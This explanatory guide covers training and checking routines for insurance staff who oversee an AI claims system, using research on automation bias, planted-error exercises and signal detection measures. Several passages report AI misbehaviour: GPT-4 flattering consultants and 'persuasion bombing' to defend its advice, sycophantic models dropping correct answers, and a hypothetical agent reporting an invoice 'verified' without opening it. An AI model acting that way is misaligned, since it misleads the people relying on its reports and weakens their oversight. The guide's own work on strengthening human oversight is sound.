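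This is encouraging, but the study had no untaught comparison group, everyone saw the same questions twice, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Some lessons also made people worse at anticipating failures. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, and the researchers think people applied descriptions to questions that did not fit them. GPT-3.5 was also long out of date by then, so the study supports the teaching method but not any particular list of weaknesses.

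Stringham and colleagues offer two measures for deciding which patterns to teach:

coverage = wrong outputs that fit the pattern / all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern / right outputs that fit it

Suppose that 15 of the claims system's 50 wrong recommendations a week, and 45 of its 950 right ones, are refusals that depend on a scanned report. The coverage is 30% and the error ratio is 0.33, so one such refusal in four is wrong. That is well worth a lesson. "Water damage claims" might cover 30 of the wrong recommendations but also 370 of the right ones. Only 7.5% of those are wrong, barely more than the overall 5%, so teaching this pattern would mostly make handlers suspicious of good advice. A pattern that fits one wrong recommendation and one right one has a high error ratio but covers only 2% of the errors. It belongs in a reference list. (These figures are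 invented.)

### Why people miss rare errors

Practice also has to prepare people for how rarely errors appear. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

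When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become less willing to report that they have found one. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that this unwillingness explains much of the effect, and that people's ability to tell targets from other objects changes less. Approvers of claims are under the same pressure because "nothing wrong here" is nearly always the correct answer, though the percentages from picture searches can't be assumed to hold for claims files.

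The effect complicates the design of exercises. If the AI's recommendations are wrong in half of the practice cases, trainees will catch more errors partly because they become more willing to reject. Back at work, they may reject too many sound recommendations for a while and then gradually return to accepting nearly everything. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people's judgement steadier during long stretches when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

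Airport screeners face an extreme version of the problem because hardly any passengers pack a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, a message explains that the threat was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without it. A message also appears if the screener misses it. Screeners therefore see far more threats than passengers bring, and they learn within seconds whether they caught the fake ones.

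### An exercise set of 40 cases

The insurer can build a set of exercises from its own system's mistakes. Complaints and appeals will supply wrongful refusals but few overpayments, because people rarely complain about receiving too much money. The trainer also needs a random sample of past claims, which experts decide again from the file without seeing the AI's recommendation. At an error rate of 5%, 240 claims should yield about 12 errors, though the trainer may need more claims to find enough errors of each type. The trainer should remove claimants' personal details before using the cases.

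Next, the trainer sorts the errors by what a handler must do to catch them. For the approvers, three types might be enough: the system has misread a document, applied the wrong policy term, or failed to flag a problem such as an invoice that the insurer has already paid. Four errors of each type and 28 correct recommendations make a set of 40 cases.

About eight of the 28 correct recommendations should look wrong at first sight, such as a harsh refusal that the policy clearly supports. Without them, trainees could do well by rejecting anything that seems odd. Every type should include both payments and refusals where the insurer's records allow.

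Trainees work through four blocks of ten, in which errors become rarer.

| Block | Misread document | Wrong policy term | Unflagged problem | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The trainer shuffles each block and does not announce how many errors it contains. Each case takes four minutes, including feedback, and a block takes 40 minutes, so the team could do one block a week for a month.

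Trainees decide each case as they did in the 40-minute session on confirmation bias, but they must now give a reason that includes a fact from the file and its page number, for example "page 4: pipe split overnight". "Checked the plumber's report" isn't enough, because the students in Berlin who looked but didn't take in what they saw could have written the same thing.

Trainees again get feedback before the next case, including how common the error is, for instance that the system misread 6 of 50 scanned plumbers' reports. They also need feedback when the system's recommendation is correct, or they will remember only the failures. When a trainee misses an error, a later session should include a different claim with the same type of error, because repeating the same claim would test only whether the trainee remembers it.

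Even in the last block, errors are twice as common as in real work, where the rate is 5%. At that rate, a trainee would need 80 cases to see four errors, which is too many for a course. No trial has tested this exact set. The insurer should replace cases when an update fixes the errors in them.

Clerks and agent supervisors need different material. For clerks, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) is a useful model. The study put false information into an LLM's answers, modelled on real LLM mistakes such as invented facts and outdated information. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied on the LLM too much often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly first. A trainer can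 watch for both habits while a clerk corrects a draft letter. Supervisors could practise on the report and log of an agent that released a payment without opening the invoice.

### Planted errors in live work

The insurer can also copy the airports by planting errors in the approvers' normal queue. This is most useful once the system is so reliable that each approver sees a wrong recommendation only about once every two weeks. Planting one error per approver per week would triple the number they see, and at three minutes a check it would take a team of ten a total of half an hour a week.

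Planted errors go into a system that pays people, so the insurer has to make sure they can't reach a customer. Altering the recommendation on a live claim is riskier, because a wrong refusal could go out before anyone corrects it. It is safer to copy a closed claim, give the copy a fictitious claimant and new dates, and add it to the queue. The contact details on the copy should lead to the training team, since a conscientious approver may well phone the plumber.

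The software should block any letter or payment from a planted case, whatever the approver decides, because someone relying on memory will eventually forget to cancel a payment. One person outside the claims team should keep a list of the planted cases and confirm each evening that they have all left the queue. The insurer must also keep these cases out of its claims statistics and the system's training data, or the system could learn from mistakes that the trainer invented.

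As soon as the approver decides, a message should reveal that the case was planted and show the evidence. Until then, approvers have to treat every suspicious case as real. Otherwise someone will assume that an odd refusal is another test and let it through to a family whose pipe really burst.

Managers should tell staff in advance that some cases will be planted and explain how they will use the results. In some countries, they must also consult employee representatives first. If approvers expect punishment for each miss, their safest course is to reject anything doubtful, and honest claimants will wait longer for their money.

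## Checking routines and the working conditions they need

During training, claims approvers hear the right answer within minutes. At work they have only a queue of claims and the AI's recommendations, and they may never find out which decisions were wrong. A short checking routine can substitute for the trainer's feedback if the employer allows time for it and lets approvers act on what they find.

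### The routine and what it costs

The approver takes four steps:

1. Read the claim and write down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.
2. Read the recommendation and name something that would show it to be wrong.
3. Look for it in a source that does not depend on the AI, such as the plumber's original report.
4. Decide, and note the reason with the page that supports it.

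No trial has tested the four steps together, and some steps have better evidence than others. The times in this table are guesses for the invented insurer, which should time its own staff.

| Step | Evidence that it helps | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Mixed | 4 minutes |
| Name what would show the output to be wrong | Fairly good in tasks without AI, weak in tasks with it | 30 seconds |
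| Check an independent source | Little direct evidence, but nobody can confirm an error without it | 2 minutes |
| Decide and note why | Indirect, from experiments on accountability | 30 seconds |

Each approver handles 100 recommendations a week. The last three steps would take five hours for all of them, and the full routine nearly twelve. To decide when the first step is worth four more minutes, the insurer can estimate

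extra saving = share of outputs wrong × extra share of errors caught × cost of a missed error

At 50p a minute, having approvers decide before they see the recommendation costs £2 per claim. If this raises the share of wrong recommendations they catch from 60% to 70%, 5% of recommendations are wrong, and a missed error costs £600, then deciding first saves an average of £3 per claim, before subtracting the £2. The saving is 20p if a missed error costs £40, and £25 if it costs £5,000. The insurer could therefore have approvers decide first only on the costliest fifth of claims, which would bring the total time to about six hours and twenty minutes per approver. On other claims, approvers would start with the recommendation, as they did in the training exercises.

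The ten-point gain is the shakiest number in this calculation.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The analysis covered 199 Americans, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

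When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw the suggestion chose it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced one of the three obstacles. With an obstacle, the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

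None of the three designs did reliably better than the others, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting half a minute. The obstacles also made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions (57% with them, 56% without). If people did much better with the obstacles when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% with the obstacles and 72% without, calculated from the averages. Chance could explain a gap that small. If the gap is real, the insurer's staff would make more mistakes overall with the obstacles, because losing five points on 950 sound recommendations outweighs gaining nineteen on 50 wrong ones.

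A newer trial found no overall benefit from deciding before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Deciding first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure.

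The trial did not test how well doctors catch errors, since nobody had planted any and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors. It was also flawed because doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI's answers shifted towards theirs despite its instructions to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Approvers should therefore write their provisional decision where the AI cannot read it.

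Forcing people to think does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. Forcing people to think can also be the wrong approach when they have to hurry. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes a study suggesting that people under time pressure balance speed and accuracy better if they see the AI's recommendation first.

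Deciding first protects against automation bias by giving the approver an opinion to compare with the system's, but the approver may then start defending that opinion. The provisional decision should therefore be easy to abandon, for example "probably pay, unless the leak is an old one". If the system disagrees, the approver should look for evidence against both answers.

### Naming what would show the output to be wrong

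The second step is a version of "consider the opposite", which has worked in experiments without AI. With AI, the wording of the question seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered short quizzes about the assumptions behind the plan. Another chose the plan's most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

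People who examined assumptions overlooked the fewest errors and people who answered the "what if" questions overlooked the most, but neither group differed reliably from people with no prompt. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the group that examined assumptions was less accurate than the group with no prompt. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, but the people who used it did not catch the most errors, so asking approvers which prompt they like would be a poor way to choose one.

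This is weak support for the step, but it does suggest basing the question on what the output says. An approver who is asked "This refusal assumes the leak was gradual, so where would the file show a sudden one?" knows which document to open, whereas "What if this were wrong?" leaves them to imagine an alternative.

### Checking outside the chat

Many people say they already check generative AI output for mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States by Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public information campaigns. In the survey, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time, and 13% said they always did. A quarter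 described comparing it with other sources, mostly search engines and websites.

These answers are self-reported, and people may well overstate how careful they are. The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which misses mistakes that look plausible. Some had checked at first but stopped because the tool was usually right. Others said checking defeated the purpose of using AI, which is a reasonable complaint if checking takes as long as doing the work.

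The quickest check is to ask the AI whether it is sure, but this is also one of the weakest. The model predicts its reply from text that already includes its first answer, and the question adds no new information. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

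GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation when consultants questioned it. At first it gave more statistics and supporting arguments. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested, which could lead them to override their own expert judgement.

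The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used the GPT-4 of 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. Both points are fair, since defending the recommendation was not a fault if it was defensible, and a newer model might respond differently. A newer model might also change its answer too easily, because a sycophantic model can replace a correct answer when the user doubts it.

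The value of this check depends on how differently a model responds when it is right and when it is wrong, so the case against it does not rest on one old model. Like a confident tone, "Yes, I'm sure" is weak evidence if the model would also give that reply for most of its wrong answers. The plumber's report would give the approver much stronger evidence.

Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest that companies run separate AI "judges" to criticise the first system's output. A different model is a better check than the same one, but it may have been trained on similar text or given the same garbled scan. An approver can use its objections to decide which claims to check first, but should still check the source of any claim that would have serious consequences if wrong, even if the second model agrees with it.

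The employer can make independent checks more likely by making them quick. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. So if the system's reason for refusing a claim is on page 4 of the plumber's report, the screen should link to page 4. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people relied less on wrong LLM answers when the answers listed sources. They also became more confident in their own answers, so the insurer should still find out whether approvers open the links.

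### Warnings and signals on the screen

Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fuller version that reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. They compared it with two other designs, one that highlighted words the model had given a low probability and one that gave hints from which people had to work out the answer. The 400 participants each answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and could change their answers.

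The table shows what happened on the logic questions when the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| Advice | Followed bad advice | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Hints only | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and hints reduced over-reliance, but people who saw them also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer reduced both mistakes, though not reliably on the bean task. The experiment had only two logic questions, so the disclaimer's success could partly reflect those particular questions. Hints added the most time, nearly doubling the relative time people spent on the advice in the bean task.

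An approver who sees the same disclaimer 100 times a week will probably stop reading it, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a 2026 randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. Respondents to the Google and Ad Council survey also disliked such warnings. They preferred text that told them to double-check, and some wanted to know how. The instruction "Open the scan before refusing" would tell them how, and it need only appear on claims that contain a scan.

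A signal that changes from case to case gives people more information. Qazi and colleagues tested one in 2026 with 72 physicians who had all received AI training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The software produced each rating by averaging the ratings of three LLMs from different families.

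Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the drop in the group's earlier trial, where faulty advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. The result is encouraging because a change to the screen helped people who had already taken a course.

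The physicians saw both signals together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it flagged specific recommendations as doubtful, while the general accuracy figure was the same for every case. How well the light would work elsewhere depends on whether the rating models detect the errors. Mistakes that all LLMs tend to make may be harder for them to detect than mistakes inserted by a researcher, and a shared mistake would get a green light.

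Suppose the insurer's light turns red for 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations each week and for 38 of the 950 right ones. About 44% of the red recommendations would be wrong, so approvers should examine all of them. Of the 932 others, only 20 would be wrong, but an approver who treats green as permission to skip the file will miss all 20. Large refusals need checking whatever the colour. (These figures are invented.)

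The format of an LLM's answer can also affect users' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in which radiologists did best when the LLM set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though they were familiar with that format. An insurer that redesigns its screen should therefore test the new version with planted errors before giving it to everyone, even if approvers say they like it.

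### Time, authority and accountability

If the insurer allows ninety seconds per recommendation, approvers will have two and a half hours a week for five hours of checks, so they will skip steps. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may rely on a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more time and attention than they have. Shaw and Nave's participants corrected fewer of the chatbot's mistakes under time pressure.

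The insurer can hire more approvers, give each of them fewer claims, or state openly which claims they may accept without a check. Any of these is better than requiring approvers to check every claim without giving them enough time to do it. Under that requirement, managers believe the checks happen, and the approver takes the blame when one is missed.

An approver's authority depends partly on how easy it is to disagree with the system. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it requires a form, a manager's approval and an explanation at the monthly meeting. An approver with a full queue will learn to accept doubtful refusals, even if their job description allows them to overrule the system. The insurer should ask for a one-line reason for both decisions and let approvers stop a payment or a letter without permission. Where a second opinion is necessary, the manager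 should review some acceptances as well as the rejections.

What the employer measures also affects how people check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Making students answer for their speed did not reduce these errors. In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it, though careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

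These experiments are the main evidence for the fourth step, in which the approver notes a reason, but the evidence is indirect because the participants did not write notes about insurance claims. The note creates accountability only if somebody reads a sample and compares the reasons with the files. Otherwise approvers will paste a phrase the software accepts into every claim.

The insurer should also hold approvers accountable for both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. If managers investigate only wrongful payments, approvers can protect themselves by refusing claims. A target of 40 claims an hour would undo most of the benefit of these changes, because approvers would again have only ninety seconds per claim.

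### Keeping the skill to disagree

Approvers can notice that a refusal is wrong only if they know how to judge a claim. Someone who spends years approving recommendations gets little practice at judging claims, and a new recruit may never have learned how.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that these effects appeared within minutes. In the better controlled of its two arithmetic experiments, some people solved fraction problems with GPT-5 available, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had used AI solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 73%, but its rules for excluding participants probably exaggerated the difference.

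Most of the harm seemed to fall on the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between these groups may explain part of the gap.

A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. The AI's help improved their judgements by 21% on average during the sessions, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

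Neither study shows that experts lose a skill they have practised for years. Ten minutes is too short to forget fractions, and Liu and colleagues' participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so some may have stopped trying once the help was removed. In the news study, people's unaided accuracy before each AI session did not change significantly. It declined only in the test after the conversation, when they may have been tired or still expecting help. But a checker who stops trying is still a problem for the insurer, even if they haven't lost the skill.

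As a precaution, each approver can decide five claims a week without seeing the software's recommendation. If each claim then takes twelve minutes instead of three, this adds 45 minutes a week. In the earlier example, handlers working alone were right on only 80% of claims, so the software should show its recommendation before any letter goes out, and a colleague should settle any disagreement between the approver and the software. New recruits need to decide many more claims this way before they start approving.

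### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, doubts that improvements like these go far enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. By assuming that people can, he argues, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, which creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

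Green was writing about governments, but the insurer could easily do the same. It can truthfully say that a person approves every decision whether the approvers catch 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations each week or only 5, and that may reassure a regulator or a board either way. When a family loses its claim, the insurer can blame the approver, who had ninety seconds to review it, and nobody has to ask why the company bought a system that misreads plumbers' reports.

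People in these experiments do catch some errors, and they catch more under some conditions than others, so the first part of the argument is too strong if it means that oversight never works. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. An approver who needs a manager's permission lacks the power, and one who sees only the AI's summary of the file lacks access to the facts. A tired approver at the end of a long queue may lack self-control, and one with a bonus for speed may lack the right intentions.

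An employer can influence all of these conditions, but listing them does not show that any particular workplace meets them. Green's second point still applies to every employer that has not tested its approvers. His remedy is compatible with the reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, support any proposed human oversight with evidence, and submit both justifications to public review before adopting the system. A private insurer has no equivalent public review, but it can still require the evidence before switching the system on. It should not count human approval as a safeguard until it knows how many errors the approvers catch.

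### When to change the system instead

Training is the wrong remedy if approvers who have the time, authority and knowledge still miss too many errors. It is also a poor remedy for a fault the vendor can fix. If the claims system misreads scanned reports, repairing the scanner software once is better than teaching ten people to compensate for its errors every day.

If nobody can fix the fault quickly, the insurer might withhold the doubtful recommendations, though this can lead to more mistakes. In an earlier example, 60 refusals a week depended on scanned reports, and 15 of them were wrong. If approvers decided those 60 claims alone and were right 80% of the time, they would make 12 mistakes. With the recommendations, they would miss 12 errors if they caught 20% of them, but 6 if they caught 60%. Withholding the recommendations therefore reduces mistakes only if approvers would catch fewer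 than a fifth of the wrong ones, leaving aside any sound ones they would reject.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar design with hospital clinicians. Withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions (false negatives). Perhaps some of them took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The insurer's screen should therefore show "No recommendation: read the scan" instead of a blank space.

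Another option is for the AI to show the evidence for and against each decision without making a recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes this as "Evaluative AI", a proposal by Tim Miller. Approvers then have no recommendation to accept without thinking, but the evidence takes longer to read, and the AI can still omit the plumber's report from its list. For agents, a simpler change is often enough, such as holding payments for a day so that the supervisor has a chance to stop a wrong one.

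The insurer should withdraw a system if its decisions, after the checks staff actually make, do more harm than staff would do without it. The claims system passes this test comfortably on the invented figures, because handlers working alone would make 200 mistakes in 1,000 claims. The insurer should also withdraw any system whose output nobody can check. For example, if a vendor offered software that scored claimants' honesty from their voices, the file would contain nothing to check the score against, and training could not teach an approver when to overrule it.

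## Measuring whether the training worked

The insurer needs to know how many wrong recommendations its approvers catch, whether the course raised that number, and how many correct recommendations they now reject. Most employers record attendance, satisfaction, quiz scores or self-ratings instead, because these are easier to collect.

### Why the usual records are poor measures

Companies have long measured phishing training by sending staff a fake email and counting who clicks on it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten such emails that a large American healthcare organisation sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had completed it longer ago. Most employees who clicked also got a lesson on the spot,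 but over half of those lessons lasted less than ten seconds. Spotting a fake email is different from checking a claim, but in both cases an attendance record doesn't show whether the training changed what staff do.

Satisfaction forms and quizzes can mislead too. People in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues rated one prompt most helpful but caught more errors with another. The debiasing video produced better results than the game only on the quiz.

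Well-built knowledge tests have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews 24 publications on measuring AI skills. Scores on one 20-question test predicted students' performance on tasks with generative AI better than their self-ratings did. A 12-question test for adults has population norms, with a median of 8 correct answers among German speakers. But Verí found no validated pass mark for the workplace, so an insurer that requires 9 out of 12 is using an arbitrary cutoff.

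People's ratings of their own AI literacy barely correlate with their scores on knowledge tests. Verí combined three studies with 2,765 people and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reported slightly inconsistent figures. In one of the three, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), scores on a new test correlated 0.58 with another knowledge test and 0.04 with self-ratings. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several parts of a self-rating measure with several parts of a knowledge test among 288 teachers and found correlations between 0.07 and 0.24. In the trial by Clerc and colleagues, self-reports also did not predict what the French pupils did.

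Questionnaires about habits may do better. Verí describes a 13-item scale that asks people whether they verify AI output and reflect on it. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. But an approver whose manager will read the answers has a reason to claim good habits.

### The catch rate and the false rejection rate

To measure checking, the insurer has to give people outputs whose correctness it already knows, and count two things:

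catch rate = wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs

false rejection rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

A catch rate of 70% means people over-rely on the other 30% of wrong outputs. The false rejection rate measures under-reliance.

The insurer should decide before the test how to score unclear responses. If an approver refers a claim to a colleague, it makes sense to count that as rejecting the recommendation, which does not take effect. The insurer should also read the approver's one-line reason, because someone who rejects a wrong refusal on account of the claimant's nice manner has reached the right answer by luck and won't always do so.

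For clerks, the unit can be a fact in a letter. The catch rate is then the share of wrong dates and sums they correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of right ones they change.

Supervisors of AI agents need to be tested with a scenario. Verí found no validated test of whether a person can limit an agent's permissions, recover from its mistakes and check its report against evidence. The insurer could give the supervisor an agent's report with the invoice marked "verified" and a log showing that the agent never opened it, then see whether the supervisor stops the payment. Verí suggests requiring a pass on each essential skill, so that a high quiz score cannot make up for releasing the money. Nobody has tested whether that rule works better than a total score.

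### Discrimination as a single number

Suppose an approver feels some suspicion about every AI recommendation and rejects any that arouse more than a certain level. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them look fine and some right ones look odd. If the approver lowers the cut-off, they catch more errors but also reject more good advice.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the cut-off from the ability to tell the two kinds of output apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who oversee AI. The measure of discrimination is d′, pronounced "d prime":

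d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured from the middle in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Half of the area under the curve is below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. 5% of the area is more than 1.64 standard deviations below the middle, so z(5%) is −1.64. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the Excel formula, which for rates of 70% and 5% is NORMSINV(0.7) − NORMSINV(0.05).

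A d′ of 0 means that the approver cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones at all, and a higher number is better.

### Two courses that catch the same number of errors

Suppose the insurer's approvers catch half of the wrong recommendations and wrongly reject 5% of the right ones. The insurer tries two courses, with these invented results:

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | Wrong outputs caught per week (of 50) | Right outputs rejected per week (of 950) |
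|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 25 | 47.5 |
| After course A | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 35 | 237.5 |
| After course B | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 35 | 47.5 |

Both vendors could truthfully advertise a 20-point rise in the share of errors caught. But course A also made approvers reject 190 more good recommendations a week, and they became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

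An approver with a d′ of 1.64 who saw one right and one wrong recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 88% of the time. After course A they would do so 80% of the time, and after course B 94%.

Whether course A was still worth having depends on what each mistake costs. It catches 10 more errors a week, so at £600 per missed error it saves £6,000. If each needless rejection only wastes 20 minutes of work, worth £10, the 190 extra rejections cost £1,900 and the insurer is £4,100 a week better off. But some of those rejections may end with an honest claimant losing money, and seven such cases a week, at £600 each, would cancel the gain.

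In general, course A pays only if

cost of a missed error > 19 × cost of a needless rejection

because it causes 19 extra rejections for every extra catch. The ratio gets worse as the AI improves. With 5 wrong recommendations a week instead of 50, the same change in rates would catch one more error and reject 199 more good recommendations.

Instead of running course A, the insurer could tell approvers to be more suspicious, which would cost less. If their discrimination stayed at 1.64 and they lowered their cut-off until they caught 70% of errors, they would reject about 13% of good recommendations, roughly half as many as after course A.

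### Has this happened with real training?

Something similar may have happened with games that teach people to spot fake news. Early studies reported that players identified more false stories. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of two such games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, and found that players called more stories false, including true ones. When the true and false stories were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart.

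Researchers who had developed this kind of training replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that training made people better at telling true stories from false ones without making them more suspicious in general. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, sees some room for doubt because all 33 experiments came from the same research group, so one shared flaw, such as false stories that were unrealistically easy to recognise, could affect them all. An independent study had found that training made people more sceptical but no better at telling true stories from false ones.

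The dispute continues, but both sides now measure how people respond to true stories as well as false ones. Employers should judge a course on at least both measures.

### What d′ leaves out

The insurer should report both rates next to d′, because people can shift their cut-off without any change in discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy and d′ did not differ reliably from those of people without AI, but they needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had better discrimination, but their cut-offs shifted just as much.

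The formula also assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal width is particularly doubtful. If the widths differ, d′ will change even when only the cut-off has moved, so a small difference in d′ between two groups with very different false rejection rates means little.

The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. One fix is to add 0.5 to the number of wrong outputs rejected and to the number of right outputs rejected, and 1 to the total number of outputs of each kind. Stanislaw and Todorov say this works reasonably well. If an approver catches all 12 errors in the 40-case exercise set and rejects none of the 28 right recommendations, the rates become 12.5/13 and 0.5/29, and d′ is about 3.9.

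### Designing the test

The test should use cases that nobody has seen in training. Experts should agree on the right answers from the files beforehand and drop any case they cannot agree on. Approvers should work at their normal desks and speed, because someone with ten quiet minutes per claim will catch errors that they would miss during a normal workday. The best version puts the cases into the live queue as planted errors, along with correct recommendations that the experts have also checked.

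A comparison group is essential. Ho and colleagues found that some fake emails fooled 1–2% of employees and others about 30%, while training reduced the average failure rate by only about 2 percentage points. A company that sent a hard-to-spot email in January and an easy one in June would have seen a large improvement even if its training had no effect. Similarly, the insurer's second set of claims might be easier than its first.

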